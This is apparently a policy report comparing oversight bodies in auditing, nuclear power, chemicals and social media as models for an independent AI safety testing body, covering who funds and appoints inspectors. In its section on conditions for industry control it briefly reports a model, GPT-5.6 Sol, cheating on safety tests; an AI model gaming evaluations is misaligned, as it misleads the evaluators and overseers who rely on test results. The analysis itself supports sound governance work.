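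Critics had been asking for cuts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the budget rose by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025 and that compulsory fees leave the regulator with no natural limit on its spending. Atkins similarly said that the fee works as a tax on public companies, in remarks quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). They have identified a real drawback of the design. A funder that can't withhold money over an unwelcome finding can't withhold it over waste either, so somebody else has to watch the spending.

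The Cato Institute considers the SEC's power to approve the budget an ineffective check, because the SEC accepted every increase from 2022 to 2025. The SEC has since approved a cut, so this power seems to restrain spending when the SEC's leaders want it to. It would also let a future SEC underfund an inspection programme it disliked.

*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November the board adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 that would overhaul inspections and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). Logothetis said he wanted to get back to the basics of rigorous audits.

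It is too early to know whether audits will get worse. A more focused regulator could find serious problems faster with fewer people, and someone who spent 40 years at an audit firm knows where to look. But a regulator that acts only after demonstrable harm may miss careless audits of companies that happened not to fail. Waiting for harm would defeat the purpose of an AI body, because one missed danger could do great damage.

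The PCAOB still has its legal powers. On 30 September a federal court ruled in its favor against two anonymous auditors facing disciplinary proceedings, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026). *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board has also created five specialised enforcement units, including one named the Super Intelligence Unit.

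### Why one profession let go and the other did not

The founders of the international committee gained from giving up control, because recognition made their standards far more important and the new board would not investigate them. The American audit firms had little to gain from a stronger watchdog until Enron's collapse made the old one indefensible. They would have paid for investigations that could expose them to fines and lawsuits.

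| | International standard setter | US audit oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the transfer | The SEC withheld recognition | Accounting scandals, then an act of Congress |
| Who appointed the board before | The professional bodies | The oversight board itself |
| Who appoints it now | Trustees, whom public authorities must approve | The SEC |
| Who paid before | The professional bodies | Audit firms, through dues |
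| Who pays now | At first, voluntary donors | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees |
| What the old funders kept | The choice of whether to donate | Small registration and annual fees, but no say over the budget |

In the American case, the firms' control over funding mattered most. They had not controlled appointments since 1977. In the international case, control over appointments mattered most, and the board became much more independent while its funding was still voluntary. A standard setter can survive the loss of one donor, especially if others value its work, but an examiner that loses the money for a particular investigation cannot complete it.

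The SEC's refusal to recognise the old standards also suggests how a government could influence SAFA without running it. Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory eventually, and a government could refuse to require them until the companies gave up control of the board. This pressure would work only before the tests became compulsory, because a body that already had legal powers would have much less reason to reform.

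## The nuclear industry's safety institute, which operators still control

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest example in favor of AI developers keeping control of a joint body. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants through INPO since the early 1980s, and they still control it. American audit firms, by contrast, reviewed one another's work for about 25 years before Congress put a government-supervised regulator in charge.

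In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities founded INPO two months later. This history comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

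INPO's members elect its board every year. Around 2007, the board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities, with no independent directors, according to INPO's self-description in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The board elects INPO's president and approves its budget. Operators therefore hold most of the powers that brokerages have ceded at FINRA.

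Each utility pays INPO according to the number of reactors it owns. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, an average of about $950,000 per reactor. A utility cannot easily cut its own share after a bad inspection, although the utilities together decide the total budget.

The money pays for expertise that government agencies struggle to afford. INPO matches industry salaries, and when the Deepwater Horizon commission examined it, about 60 of its roughly 400 employees were on loan from other employers.

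### From inspection to ranking

INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers borrowed for that one inspection, who are not allowed to work for the utility that owns the plant.

The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It examines maintenance, engineering and training, and watches operators in simulator exercises. It then takes a week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim only to satisfy them. The plant must respond with a plan to fix any problems. INPO follows up more closely at weak plants and arranges help from other utilities.

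INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. Every year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, and one former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

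The public never sees the grades. Secrecy makes operators more willing to admit problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades too generously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

Low grades also cost utilities money, because their insurer charges top-rated sites less. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual company owned by its policyholders, and its staff may read the grades at INPO's office. NEIL covers essentially all US nuclear utility property, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Nuclear power insurer's ratings are affirmed* (2024).

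This weakens any utility's threat to leave INPO. A utility that quit would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the Deepwater Horizon commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the utility's insurance. INPO reports that every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. Operators therefore made membership practically compulsory without a law requiring it.

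INPO also meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC does its own inspections and can close a plant.

### What INPO and the regulator did at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness owes a lot to Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors in January 1988. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

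| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 to January 1985 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Gave the plant its lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Fined the company $200,000 and criticised its management |
| November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
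| August to September 1987 | Told directors that improvements were unlikely to last, then lowered the grade to 5 again | Questioned the recovery plan and rejected the company's claim that the problems were mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Wrote to the directors and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC | |
| By September 1988 | | Imposed its largest civil penalty ever on a utility |

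The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate, who had reason to claim credit, gave a different account. The utility had hired six General Electric engineers to make its control room staff more professional. When the engineers could not get managers to deal with the operators' conduct, they reported it to the NRC. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the NRC then confirmed information early in its own investigation and ordered the shutdown.

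To its credit, INPO had noticed the plant's decline more than two years earlier. It inspected the plant ahead of schedule, wrote to the chief executive and sent a team back to check on progress. Pate also travelled to Philadelphia to raise his concerns in private. None of this changed the company enough, and INPO seems to have had no stronger measure available. The commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the NRC did not close Peach Bottom until almost 15 months after INPO first gave it a 5.

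INPO also missed how bad the plant had become. It raised the plant's grade in November 1986, but people later alleged that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to doze in front of visiting inspectors, so even a good team might not have caught them.

After the shutdown, INPO had more influence. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel told senior managers that they were failing to accept responsibility. In December 1987 Pate asked to see the company's internal investigation, and the chief operating officer resisted before giving in. INPO's reviewer found seven inches of interview records, including reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

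Pate told the directors that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior management and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. When Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, he said it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

INPO probably did more than the NRC to make the directors blame the company's leaders, since it was a body of fellow operators and had spent years recording the leaders' failures. But the plant was already shut when the directors listened to INPO, and the NRC's chairman, Zech, had made it clear that it would stay shut until the NRC was satisfied that it was safe. INPO had given the chief executive similar warnings for two years with much less effect.

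Pate's letter also gives a reason to be wary of industry control. He advised the company to minimise checks by people outside the normal chain of management, arguing that they weakened managers' accountability. He added that operators had resented the General Electric engineers and had probably behaved worse because of them. Those engineers were the outsiders who had exposed the problem, though an experienced plant manager might still agree with Pate.

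### Why operators police one another

Joseph Rees gives the best-known explanation for INPO's success in *Hostages of Each Other*, for which he interviewed well over a hundred people. After Three Mile Island, operators realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A well-run utility could spend heavily on safety and still lose its business because of a badly run one, so it had reason to care how others managed their reactors.

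Utilities had largely kept to themselves before the accident, but afterwards they had a reason to lend each other staff and press for the removal of bad managers. The mutual insurer adds a more direct financial tie, because policyholders share the cost when one of them has an accident.

But a common threat does not by itself make companies behave well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when a failure hurts a whole industry, companies are tempted to free-ride, letting the others pay for a better reputation while they save money. INPO's private rankings, the insurer's premiums and a regulator that can close a plant all make free-riding harder.

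Nuclear plants did become safer. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that over about 30 years the industry had greatly reduced emergency reactor shutdowns and cut collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission gave INPO part of the credit.

INPO's contribution to plant safety is hard to measure. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s. And since every operator joined INPO, researchers have no American plants outside it to compare. The figures are consistent with INPO having helped, but also with the NRC being responsible for most of the improvement.

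### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

The chemical industry is a better test, because many companies stayed out of its programme. It too had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

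The American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much companies had to cut pollution. Companies assessed their own progress every year. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

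*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. To avoid penalising big factories, they compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and part of the industry. They then combined these scores for each company and measured the change from year to year.

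Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to join, perhaps because membership protected them from criticism. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, so the association could truthfully report great progress even though its members had not led it.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that membership did not visibly help. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The estimate then depended only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The programme also covered more than emissions.

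King and Lenox thought the nature of the threat might explain the result. Overfishing eventually reduces a fisherman's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly when the public finds out. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving their public image, even if they go on polluting. INPO had less temptation to do this because an accident could destroy an expensive plant, and because the NRC, which King and Lenox called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (a phrase from Rees), had its own inspectors.

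The chemical industry later strengthened its programme. A representative replied in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later reviewed such programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* and wrote that the effective ones rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

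### A safety institute apart from the oil lobby

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The investigating commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, with inspectors on loan from companies and strong support from chief executives. The government would keep final responsibility for safety.

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, which the government often adopted as regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist and had opposed rules that would have made drilling safer and more expensive. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator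 could easily meet.

The commission therefore accepted that an industry could inspect itself, but not through an organisation that also worked to resist regulation. API nevertheless created the Center for Offshore Safety soon after the spill. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* later suggested making the centre independent of API so that it could fill the role the commission had wanted.

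For AI, this is a reason to keep model testing out of the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the Forum's directors in 2025 worked in policy or public affairs, and they would find it awkward to publish evidence for a law that their employers opposed. Making SAFA a separate organisation would help only if the companies sent different people to SAFA's board and kept the organisation out of lobbying.

### The conditions for industry control

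Operators could control INPO and still get useful inspections because they shared the consequences of an accident and competed little with one another. They also had a strong regulator, agreed measures of safety and a fairly stable technology. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

AI developers share some risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to restrictions on every company. So far, however, the government has mostly acted against individual models, as it did in June 2026, and customers could presumably use a competitor's product in the meantime. Zuckerberg's view that each company should answer for its own products also suggests that some developers do not feel that their fortunes depend on one another. Developers could give themselves a larger financial stake in one another's safety by insuring one another against accidents, as nuclear operators do.

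Competition is a more serious difficulty. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so one could lend engineers to another without losing customers. When one AI developer is delayed, its rivals have an opportunity to gain on it. The small number of AI developers makes this worse. In 2010 INPO could draw inspectors from 25 other utilities. If SAFA made up its teams the same way, about 13 of the 20 people who inspected Google would come from OpenAI and Anthropic. They would learn a direct rival's secrets and have a commercial reason to find fault, or they might go easy on Google in the hope of similar treatment later.

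Closer cooperation would also raise antitrust questions. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that such questions are a bigger problem for oil companies than for regulated utilities, and AI developers are in the same position as the oil companies.

The regulatory backstop is also much weaker for AI. At Peach Bottom, INPO needed a regulator that could confirm a report of misconduct and act on it without INPO's help. The NRC licenses every reactor and could keep the plant closed for as long as it thought necessary. No agency is due to supervise SAFA, and developers do not need a licence to release a model. The government's interventions in June show that it can act, but its own testers may lack the expertise to keep up.

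Nuclear inspectors also know roughly what a safe plant looks like. They can count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation, then compare the results with those from dozens of other plants over many years. Much of an INPO grade depends on judgement, but inspectors can check that judgement against these numbers. AI evaluators have no comparable record, and a model may cheat on their tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If experts cannot agree on what counts as safe, the companies that control the board can more easily choose a definition that suits them.

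Finally, INPO inspects a few known reactor designs at fixed sites, so a lesson from one plant usually remains useful at others for years. Hassabis expects that an AI body might at first have to update its tests every quarter. Under INPO's two-year cycle, a developer could release several models between inspections.

Companies with new types of reactor are entering the nuclear business, and their arrival may soon show how much INPO has depended on a stable industry. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that TerraPower is the first developer of advanced reactors to become a member. In the society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that a committee was listening to newcomers' concerns and considering how INPO might change its support for them. Some newcomers, but not all,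 had joined INPO's supplier programme.

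## GIFCT and Meta's Oversight Board

Social media companies resemble AI developers more closely than nuclear operators do. They compete hard for users, change their products constantly and, in the United States, need no licence to operate. They have created two safety bodies that are legally separate from them. Several companies fund the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which has its own staff but a board made up of company representatives. Meta alone funds the Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta cannot take back the money it has given or remove a member over a ruling, but it has kept most of the control over what the Oversight Board may decide.

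### How GIFCT became a separate organisation

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started GIFCT in 2017 to stop ISIS and other terrorist groups from exploiting their platforms. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the killings. That September, according to GIFCT's *About* page, the four companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit with its own technology, programming and operations teams. They made the announcement at an event that the leaders of New Zealand and France were hosting alongside the UN General Assembly. Like the dealers who ran the NASD, the companies reorganised their joint body after a public failure and under government scrutiny.

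The four founders also supplied the new organisation's board (GIFCT, 2022). A human rights assessment that GIFCT published in 2021 recommended expanding the board beyond them, as did GIFCT's own advisory committee. The board changed its rules in 2024, and in December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that members had elected two more companies, Discord and Twitch, for 2026. The change took about four years and gave seats only to other technology companies.

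In 2026 Meta, Microsoft and YouTube held three of the five seats on GIFCT's board, and Meta chaired it. By November the board was opening another elected seat (GIFCT, 2026). A sixth seat would end the founders' majority, but if the board decides by simple majority, the three could still block a motion by voting together. All six directors would represent companies whose services terrorists might use.

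### What the staff run and what the companies kept

GIFCT's staff, led by executive director Naureen Chowdhury Fink, have some influence. They wrote the strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, which the board adopted, and they have handled the whole process of admitting new members since 2025.

The companies kept the power to appoint directors and to change the by-laws, which the board rewrote in 2024. They presumably also hire the executive director and approve the budget, since their representatives govern the organisation. GIFCT is a charity for tax purposes, but that has not required it to put any outsiders on its board.

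Outsiders sit on an Independent Advisory Committee instead. GIFCT's governance page lists ten members from civil society, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. The chair must come from outside government. The committee meets alongside the board and gives it an annual report on priorities and past performance. This is more than the Frontier Model Forum has done. However, GIFCT's board periodically reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies can decide who advises them. In November 2026 the board was planning to reshape the committee into a more "flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". The change could improve the advice, but it could also make it easier to leave out advisers the companies find inconvenient.

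The companies also control the money. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) recorded $3.2 million in contributions from members and $3.3 million in spending. Contributions are voluntary, but GIFCT suggests an amount based on each company's revenue and puts companies that give more than $750,000 in a "leadership" tier. At most four companies can have been in that tier, because five would have given more than the total. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube were all in it, they supplied at least 70 per cent of the contributions.

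GIFCT's membership has grown much faster than that kind of funding could. It had 33 members at the end of 2024 and 39 a year later, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). GIFCT's year-end review, *2025* (2025), lists TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic among the six new members. By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 members. A long membership list does little to protect a body if a few companies provide most of its funding. The US audit regulator is much safer in this respect because thousands of companies have to pay its fee.

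### The shared database

GIFCT's best-known tool is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and documents. When a member finds a propaganda video, it can compute the video's hash and add it to the database. Other members can then check their own services for matches without receiving the video or learning who posted it. At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 330,000 distinct images, 78,000 videos and 200 text items.

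Each company decides under its own terms of service whether to use the database and what to do about a match, so a match does not automatically remove content. The founders therefore kept their power over moderation. They gave GIFCT a way to spread information, much like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share jailbreaks.

Mistakes in GIFCT's database can do more harm to outsiders, though. A bad jailbreak report wastes a security team's time, but a wrongly labelled video could be removed from several platforms at once, along with the posts of people who had good reasons to share it. Many of the labels require judgement. The database began with material from groups on a UN sanctions list, but it now also covers attackers' manifestos and other content that companies classify by the behaviour it shows. At the end of 2024, about 91 per cent of the hashes had a behavioural label, and three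 quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts. Two companies could disagree about whether a clip glorifies an attack or documents it.

Members can record such disagreements, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had received any feedback, nearly all of it positive. That could mean the entries are very good, or that hardly anyone checks them. In 2024 a university research consortium led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can still access the database.

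### Why the companies still hold the board

Critics doubt that such a body would confront its own members. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* points out that members fund GIFCT and founders' employees govern it, and questions whether it has the "power and incentive" to demand changes from them. The article adds that companies can use membership as an excuse, citing it as proof that they have met their responsibility for safety. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, argued in its 2020 *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* that the industry had failed to deliver the clear standards it had promised for removing extremist content.

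Twitter's change of owner caused a different problem. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X, and it kept its founder's seat on GIFCT's board. In August 2024, BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility* relayed a Sunday Times report that GIFCT's members thought X's place on the board was damaging the group's credibility, because the Palestinian militant group Hamas was posting on X. X had left the board by the time GIFCT published its 2024 annual report in July 2025, but was still listed among the companies using or joining the database. A body that reserves seats for its founders, as SAFA would for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, depends on them staying committed to its purpose under any future owner.

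The companies run GIFCT themselves mainly because they need one another's help. Terrorists move from one service to the next, and board members told the 2026 member forum that GIFCT lets companies work together against a harm that none of them can handle alone. GIFCT describes the board's role as balancing oversight with collaboration. Microsoft's Courtney Gregoire, who chaired the board in 2024, presented that year's rule changes as a way to make GIFCT more accountable and involve more members. Smaller companies probably do benefit, since they gain access to expertise that only the large platforms can afford. Fink told CTC's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that GIFCT's research network, based at King's College London, was a key part of its offer to members.

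As with the Frontier Model Forum, the need to cooperate is a good reason for companies to run the information exchange, but not for every director to come from a company.

But outside directors would not give the critics everything they want. Even if they published a damning report about a member, GIFCT still could not make that member take down a video. Ghayda Hassan, who chaired the advisory committee until 2025, was fairly positive about the existing structure. She wrote in the 2024 annual report that the committee and the board had become "mature, constructive" bodies, but complained that governments, civil society and the technology industry were all failing to make bold decisions. Her committee's advice eventually led to a larger board, but the companies chose when to follow it and who could fill the new seats.

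### The Oversight Board's trust

Meta's Oversight Board has only one funder, so it is not a joint body. It is still relevant to AI developers because Meta, then called Facebook, did much more than GIFCT's founders to protect the people who would judge it.

Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta's Oversight Board to be a kind of "supreme court" for difficult content decisions. Under the charter Meta published in September 2019, when it was still called Facebook, users who lose an appeal to the company can take their case to the board. Zuckerberg promised that the board's decisions would be binding even if he disagreed, according to an AFP story carried by Space Mart (*Zuckerberg*, 2019).

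Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. Facebook, as the company was then called, committed an initial $130 million to the trust in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Every year the board submits a budget to the trust, which approves it and releases the money. The plan called for at least three individual trustees and one corporate trustee, according to Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019). The trust also owns a company that employs the board's staff, under an agreement listed in the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*.

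The trust is irrevocable. The Oversight Board explained in 2022 that Meta cannot ask for its contributions back and that the trustees can spend them only on funding, managing and overseeing the board. The American audit firms refused to pay for an investigation in 2000, but Meta cannot do the same because it has already handed over the money.

Facebook had more influence over who filled the first posts. It ran the search for the original trustees with help from a recruitment firm. Under the charter, it chose the board's first co-chairs and then selected the other founding members jointly with them. After that, the board was to choose new members, whom the trustees would formally appoint. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions in cases. A founder can therefore pick the first members of an independent body without keeping any power to punish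 them. Its choices may still influence the body for years, because those members help choose their successors.

### What binds Meta and what is only advice

Meta has agreed to be bound by the board's decisions on individual cases, such as a ruling that it should restore a post. The board also recommends policy changes and gives opinions when Meta asks for them, but Meta can reject both. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, distinguished between "binding case decisions and non-binding recommendations" in a 2022 tweet quoted in Telangana Today.

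A policy affects far more people than a single case does. Suppose Meta changes a rule and removes a million posts as a result. The board could order Meta to restore one of them and recommend that it reverse the change. Meta would have to restore the post but could keep the new rule.

Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta implemented 75 per cent of the more than 300 recommendations the Oversight Board made in five years. In 2024, for example, Meta agreed to change how it labelled AI-generated and altered content after the board issued an opinion, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

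These figures leave at least 75 recommendations that Meta had not implemented. The percentage also gives a request for clearer notice to users the same weight as a request to reverse a major policy. To be effective, the board may also avoid recommendations that Meta is sure to refuse, which would raise the rate without making Meta any more compliant. The record is still respectable, given that Meta could have ignored the advice.

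Meta has been less willing to involve the board in its most politically sensitive decisions. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for the board's guidance on moderating content about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Meta could withdraw the request because it had made it voluntarily.

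In January 2025 Zuckerberg began dismantling Meta's US fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that many people saw this as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration. The board rebuked Meta in April for making the changes "hastily", but it had no power to suspend them. Meta's replacement for fact-checking lets users add notes to posts. In September 2026, the company was planning to test it in 16 South American countries. The German report *Meta* (2026) says the board saw some benefits for free expression but warned of the risks.

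### Four rounds of funding

Meta has announced funding for the board four times.

| Announced | Amount | Period it was meant to cover | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years | About $22 million |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | $50 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years | At least $30 million |
| May 2026 | $13 million | A top-up to last through 2028 | Depends on what the trust already held |

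The periods overlap, so the averages do not show what the board spent each year. Meta made the second contribution less than three years into the six that the first was supposed to cover, either because the board cost more than Facebook had expected or because Meta wanted to give it a larger reserve. The July 2022 contribution also came only two months after the dispute over Ukraine, so Meta was apparently willing to keep funding the board even while withholding an important subject from it.

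That willingness had weakened by 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had significantly reduced the board's funding that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying altogether after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The sources attributed this partly to Meta's need to cut costs while building AI infrastructure, so it may not have been a punishment for any particular ruling.

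In May Meta committed another $13 million to the board, less than half of what it had earlier pledged for a single year. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, welcomed the money and said that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases, answering questions about them and responding publicly to recommendations. The funding secured the board's operations through 2028. Meta was reportedly considering what to do after that, so the ending that Platformer had described was still possible.

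An irrevocable trust protects the Oversight Board only until the money runs out. Meta cannot use past contributions to influence a ruling, but board members know that Meta will decide whether to contribute more. The longer the trust's money lasts, the less any one ruling is likely to affect that decision.

The Oversight Board's members still seem to feel free to embarrass Meta, which pays for their work. In October 2026 the board criticised Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and about an election in Brazil (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Meta had already blamed technical glitches, so this criticism may not have taken much courage, but the board had also attacked Zuckerberg's own policy in 2025.

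### Who decides what the board may examine

The board could reduce its dependence on Meta by working for other companies too. It has taken steps to do so, but Meta had declined to proceed as of April 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Platformer described one option in which, after a break with Meta, the trust would create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms. The trust could outlast the relationship, but the new entity would have to find companies willing to obey it. Carozza also wants to share the board's lessons with AI developers.

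GIFCT and the Oversight Board have nearly opposite weaknesses. GIFCT could take on almost any project related to online terrorism, but its directors work for the companies that such a project might embarrass. Meta protected the Oversight Board's members from this conflict of interest, but it lets them make binding decisions only about individual pieces of content.

AI developers could easily do the same. SAFA's founders could put several years' funding into an irrevocable trust and let its trustees appoint a board of respected scientists, so that no company could dismiss a scientist or withhold money over a finding. But the charter might still exclude models that developers use only internally. If it made only decisions about single models binding, a developer could accept a two-week delay to one launch while rejecting every recommendation about how it trains its models.

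When Meta refers fewer questions to the Oversight Board, millions of users can still appeal to it against Meta's decisions. An AI testing body would lack a similar source of cases, because hardly anyone outside a developer knows that an unreleased model exists. It would therefore need the right to choose which models it examines, and it could also let developers' employees refer models to it in confidence.

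## Experiments and studies on who pays the examiner

The histories of the NASD and the Public Oversight Board cannot show how much the funders' powers changed what examiners reported, because nobody can rerun them with a different funder. Researchers came much closer to such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they changed the terms on which auditors worked for some factories but not others.

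### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board.

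The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it allowed the regulator to withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

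Working with the regulator, Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants that they identified as eligible for audits around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
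- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and other particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges'. Honest mistakes would have been more scattered, so auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously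 good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them, since auditors still reported more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. For founders of an AI body, this result suggests that the terms on which they employ scientists matter as well as the scientists' reputations.

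Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the drop in false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

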